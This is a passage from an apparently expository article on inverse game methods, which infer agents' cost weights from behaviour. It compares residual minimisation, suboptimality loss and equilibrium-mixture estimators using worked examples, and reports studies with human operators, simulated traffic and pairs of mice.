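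Residual minimisation returns the weights along with a measure of how nearly the behaviour satisfies the optimality conditions. Karg, Kienzle and colleagues (2024) prove in *Trustworthiness of Optimality Condition Violation in Inverse Dynamic Game Methods* that an observer cannot use this measure to detect a wrong model.

The residual measures how steep the agent's cost is at the observed behaviour, not how far that behaviour is from the best one. Suppose an agent stops at 2. Under the cost 0.01(x − 5)², the slope there is −0.06 and the squared residual is 0.0036. Under the cost (x − 2.1)², the slope is −0.2 and the squared residual is 0.04. The first cost has the smaller residual, although its minimum is at 5 and the second cost's is at 2.1. Fixing one weight at 1 keeps the whole cost from shrinking, but a cost with several terms can still be nearly flat in some directions.

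According to Karg and colleagues, the weights with the smallest residual are sure to reproduce the behaviour best only if the optimality conditions are sufficient as well as necessary for an equilibrium, the observer knows the right cost terms, and the method excludes the all-zero solution.

They show the effect of a missing term with one agent whose objective penalizes its distance from a target, its speed and its effort. When they left out the distance term, the weights with the smallest residual clearly differed from the weights that best reproduced the motion, and the two sets of weights led to motions that did not follow even similar trends.

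Even when the assumed game has the right terms, a small residual does not guarantee an accurate trajectory. The team generated the motion of two robots from a known game and fitted the same game to it. Because of how they had rewritten the cost of missing the target, the optimality conditions were no longer sufficient. The fit with the smallest residual, about 0.0000001, had a trajectory error (a sum of scaled gaps in positions and controls) of about 2,800. When they required large weights on reaching the target, the residual rose to 0.0028 but the trajectory error fell to 12.6.

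In the main test, eight participants in four pairs used game controllers to steer simulated robots to target points without hitting each other. They could not talk, and each pair had ten practice trials before the ten recorded ones. In 26 of the 40 recorded trials, both robots reached their targets without a collision. For each of these, the team found one set of weights by minimising the residual and another by minimising the trajectory error directly, which requires solving the game for every guess at the weights. The table shows five of the trials.

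| Pair and trial | Smallest residual | Trajectory error with those weights | Smallest trajectory error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 3, trial 20 | 18.5 | No equilibrium found | 731 |
| Pair 1, trial 14 | 23.6 | 353 | 250 |
| Pair 2, trial 15 | 30.3 | 1,200 | 258 |
| Pair 4, trial 16 | 1,100 | 1,300 | 270 |
| Pair 3, trial 18 | 2,100 | No equilibrium found | 777 |

Trial 20 of pair 3 has the smallest residual in the table, but the game's fit to it is the second worst of all 26 trials. In 19 trials, the solver could not compute an equilibrium for the weights with the smallest residual.

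The direct method tests the model, and here the model failed. The trajectory error was about 13 when the game generated the motion, but 250 in the best human trial. The participants sped up and slowed down several times, as if they were heading for a series of intermediate points and choosing each one after seeing what the other person did. A game with one fixed target per player cannot produce that pattern. The predicted positions, unlike the predicted controls, were still close to the real ones in most trials, which may be enough for a robot that only needs to avoid collisions.

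Karg and colleagues recommend first using the direct method offline to check how well the assumed game fits the behaviour. If the best fit is good enough for the purpose, the residual method can quickly estimate weights for new people or changed habits. In a simulation with the right cost terms and noisy measurements, the two methods gave nearly identical trajectories. In the human study, the residual method took about half a second per trial and the direct method about 73 minutes.

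### Measuring what a player could have gained

A different measure avoids the mistake in the example of the agent that stopped at 2. Under the cost 0.01(x − 5)², moving to the best position would have saved the agent 0.09, and under (x − 2.1)² it would have saved 0.01. The possible gain favours the cost that predicts better. Goktas and colleagues fit games by minimising such gains, and Feik and colleagues develop the idea for noisy data from many contexts. Their *suboptimality loss* for an observed set of actions x̂ in context s is

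ℓ_sub(θ) = Σᵢ maxₓᵢ [Uᵢ(xᵢ, x̂₋ᵢ, s; θ) − Uᵢ(x̂, s; θ)],

the total that the players could have gained if each had changed only its own action. The loss is zero exactly when x̂ is an equilibrium.

If the utilities are linear in θ, the gain from each possible deviation is also linear in θ. The largest of these gains is convex in θ, so a descent method cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Each step needs only each player's best response to the others' observed actions, which can be found without solving the game. The scale of θ still has to be fixed, because halving every weight halves the loss.

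An older method uses the *inverse variational inequality loss*, which assumes that each agent's utility keeps the slope it has at the observed action all the way to the edge of the agent's allowed range. In the example of two agents on a line, with goals of 0 and 3 and both weights equal to 1, suppose a sensor reports the positions as 1 and 2.2 instead of 1 and 2. Agent 1 would have gained 0.02 by moving to 1.1 and agent 2 would have gained 0.08 by moving to 2, so the suboptimality loss is 0.10. If both agents can move anywhere between 0 and 10, the older loss is 5.36 for the same error.

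Feik and colleagues prove that their loss lies between a multiple of the squared prediction error and the older loss:

(μ − L/2) ℓ_pred ≤ ℓ_sub ≤ ℓ_VI.

Here L limits how sharply each player's utility curves, and μ measures how firmly the game as a whole pulls the players towards a single equilibrium. A small loss is therefore guaranteed to mean good predictions only if μ is more than half of L. The line game does not meet this condition, since μ = 2 and L = 4, but a direct calculation shows that the loss there is still at least half the squared prediction error. The guarantee also does not apply if the game may have more than one equilibrium.

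Feik and colleagues tested both losses on 20 simulated firms that choose how much to sell in seven markets. They drew 50 sets of true parameters, estimated each from 20 contexts, and predicted the firms' choices in 50 new contexts. With almost no noise, both losses led to nearly perfect predictions. Once noise reached about 5% of the size of the firms' choices, the older method's prediction error rose sharply. It fitted the inconsistent data by flattening the utilities, so more data made its predictions worse. The suboptimality loss remained accurate over a much wider range of noise and improved with more data. The two losses are identical if a player's utility is linear in its own action.

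The noise in this test disturbs choices that otherwise follow the assumed utilities, so the result does not cover terms missing from those utilities. Feik and colleagues also point out that the inferred parameters can be wrong even when the predictions are perfect, and that the field usually judges such methods by their predictions.

### When the game has several equilibria

Two cars, A and B, reach an intersection together. A car that goes alone gains 1, a car that waits gets 0, and if both go, each loses 10. The cars take turns in two equilibria, one with A first and one with B first. If an observer's solver always returns the equilibrium with A first, it can match A waiting while B goes only if going first has negative value for A. The observer therefore infers that A does not want to cross, and would expect A to wait even at an empty intersection.

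Checking the observed actions directly avoids this error. A would lose 10 by going too, and B would lose 1 by waiting, so the suboptimality loss for the true payoffs is zero. But the observer still has to guess which equilibrium the agents will play next to predict their actions.

In their study with human operators, Karg and colleagues solved each game twice, because two robots that swap places can pass each other on either side. The first search started from a guess in which the robots stay where they are, and the second from the mirror image of the first solution. They kept whichever solution was closer to the recording. This works when the researcher can list the alternatives in advance.

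Another approach estimates how often the agents play each equilibrium. In *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games*, Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026) do this for two players with two actions each. They use *correlated equilibrium*, in which a shared signal recommends an action to each player and neither gains by disobeying. An example is a traffic light that lets each of two drivers go first equally often. In the games they study, every correlated equilibrium is a mixture of at most five basic ones, so they estimate the mixture together with the payoff weights.

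With data from a correlated equilibrium in simulated traffic, the average error in the weights was 0.017, compared with 0.111 for an earlier method. The improvement was smaller in a game with fixed payoffs, where the errors were 0.084 and 0.126 with 2,000 observations. Such a game yields only three independent frequencies, while the mixture alone has four free parameters, so the recovered weights probably also depend on where the search starts.

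When the simulated drivers had no signal to coordinate them, the estimators based on correlated equilibrium no longer fit. A third estimator assumes that each driver responds, with some error, to the other's last action. It predicted 72.6% of the choices correctly, whether the team fixed the drivers' rationality levels or estimated them, but estimating them brought the predicted frequencies of joint actions closer to the observed ones.

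Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2025), in *Inverse Mixed Strategy Games with Generative Trajectory Models*, represent each agent's plan as a distribution over trajectories, known as a *mixed strategy*. A neural network learns what each agent would do if nobody else were there, given its recent motion and its goal. The game then changes this solo distribution qᵢ into the agent's strategy pᵢ, which minimises

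Σⱼ E[ℓ(xᵢ, xⱼ)] + D(pᵢ‖qᵢ).

The first term is the expected cost of coming close to the others, and the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises moving away from the solo distribution.

The solver draws sample trajectories from the solo distribution and repeatedly lowers the weights of those that conflict with other agents' likely paths. Suppose an agent is equally likely to pass on the left or the right, a conflict has a cost of 2, and the other agent has an 80% chance of going left. The expected costs are 1.6 for left and 0.4 for right. Multiplying each weight by exp(−cost) and rescaling gives probabilities of 23% for left and 77% for right. Every step is differentiable, so a second network can learn the interaction cost ℓ from recordings.

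Sun and colleagues tested their method against agents that play a different game from the one it assumes. Five agents crossed a circle to opposite points, and a standard dynamic game solver controlled all of them except the robot. With their method, the robot collided in 1% of the tests with perfect measurements and 2% with noisy ones. A robot that knew the other agents' solver and cost form, but had to guess their individual weights, also collided in 2%. A robot that used only the solo network collided in 8%. The learned cost is a neural network, so it has no named weights to compare with the true ones. The training data also came from the same solver that controlled the test agents.

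### What the tests on real behaviour measured

In much of the work on inverse games, researchers simulate the other agents with the same solver and form of cost function that the estimator assumes. Because the researchers set the true cost weights, these tests can measure how close the inferred weights are to them. They cannot show that the assumed decision rule is wrong, because the simulated agents follow it. The next table lists tests on living subjects, and simulated tests in which at least some of the behaviour did not come from the assumed model.

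| Study | Who was observed | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and Czarnecki | Drivers at one intersection | Fit to choices of manoeuvre and trajectory |
| Sarkar and colleagues | Drivers in three datasets | Accuracy of predicted choices |
| Karg and colleagues | Eight people steering simulated robots | Match to positions and controls |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Four road users in one scene | Match to paths |
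| Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-UITD* | Five pairs of mice | Rewards compatible with the animals' choices |
| Aguirre Salazar and colleagues | Cars in a traffic simulator | Accuracy of predicted choices |
| Sun and colleagues | Agents run by another game solver | Collisions and the robot's cost |

No test on living subjects measured the error in the inferred weights, because nobody can observe a driver's true weight on safety. Geiger and Straehle's test on recorded highway merges has the same limit, since it measured only the accuracy of predicted paths.

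Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method looks for rewards that are compatible with the recorded behaviour, meaning that they make the actions an animal took more likely than alternatives it could have taken. They do not claim that no other rewards would fit. The method takes each agent's expectations about the others from how the others behaved in the recordings, rather than imposing an equilibrium, and scores each action by the rewards that would follow on average. Training alternates between ranking the recorded actions above random alternatives and keeping each score consistent with the score one step later. The method needs no simulator, which matters because nobody has an accurate one for animals.

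The team first tested the method on simulated tasks with known rewards. When agents could move continuously, the correlation between inferred and true rewards was 0.83 in a cooperative task, but 0.34 for the attacker in a competitive one. In a third task, agents cooperated for a large prize in half the recordings and competed for small ones in the other half. When agents chose from a discrete set of moves, an older adversarial method learned only to compete, while the new method reproduced both patterns.

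The mice had to go to the same reward zone to get a reward, and each pair settled into a leader and a follower. Zhang and colleagues let the inferred rewards depend on only three variables: the animal's own position, its partner's position and the distance between them. The leaders' inferred rewards depended mainly on their own position, and the followers' on being close to their partner. At short distances, the difference between the roles was statistically significant (p = 0.026), but there were only five pairs.

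This matches what an observer would see in the arena, but the result also depends on the restriction. If a follower stays close because its partner usually knows where the food is, a model without a term for that knowledge will attribute this behaviour to a preference for company.
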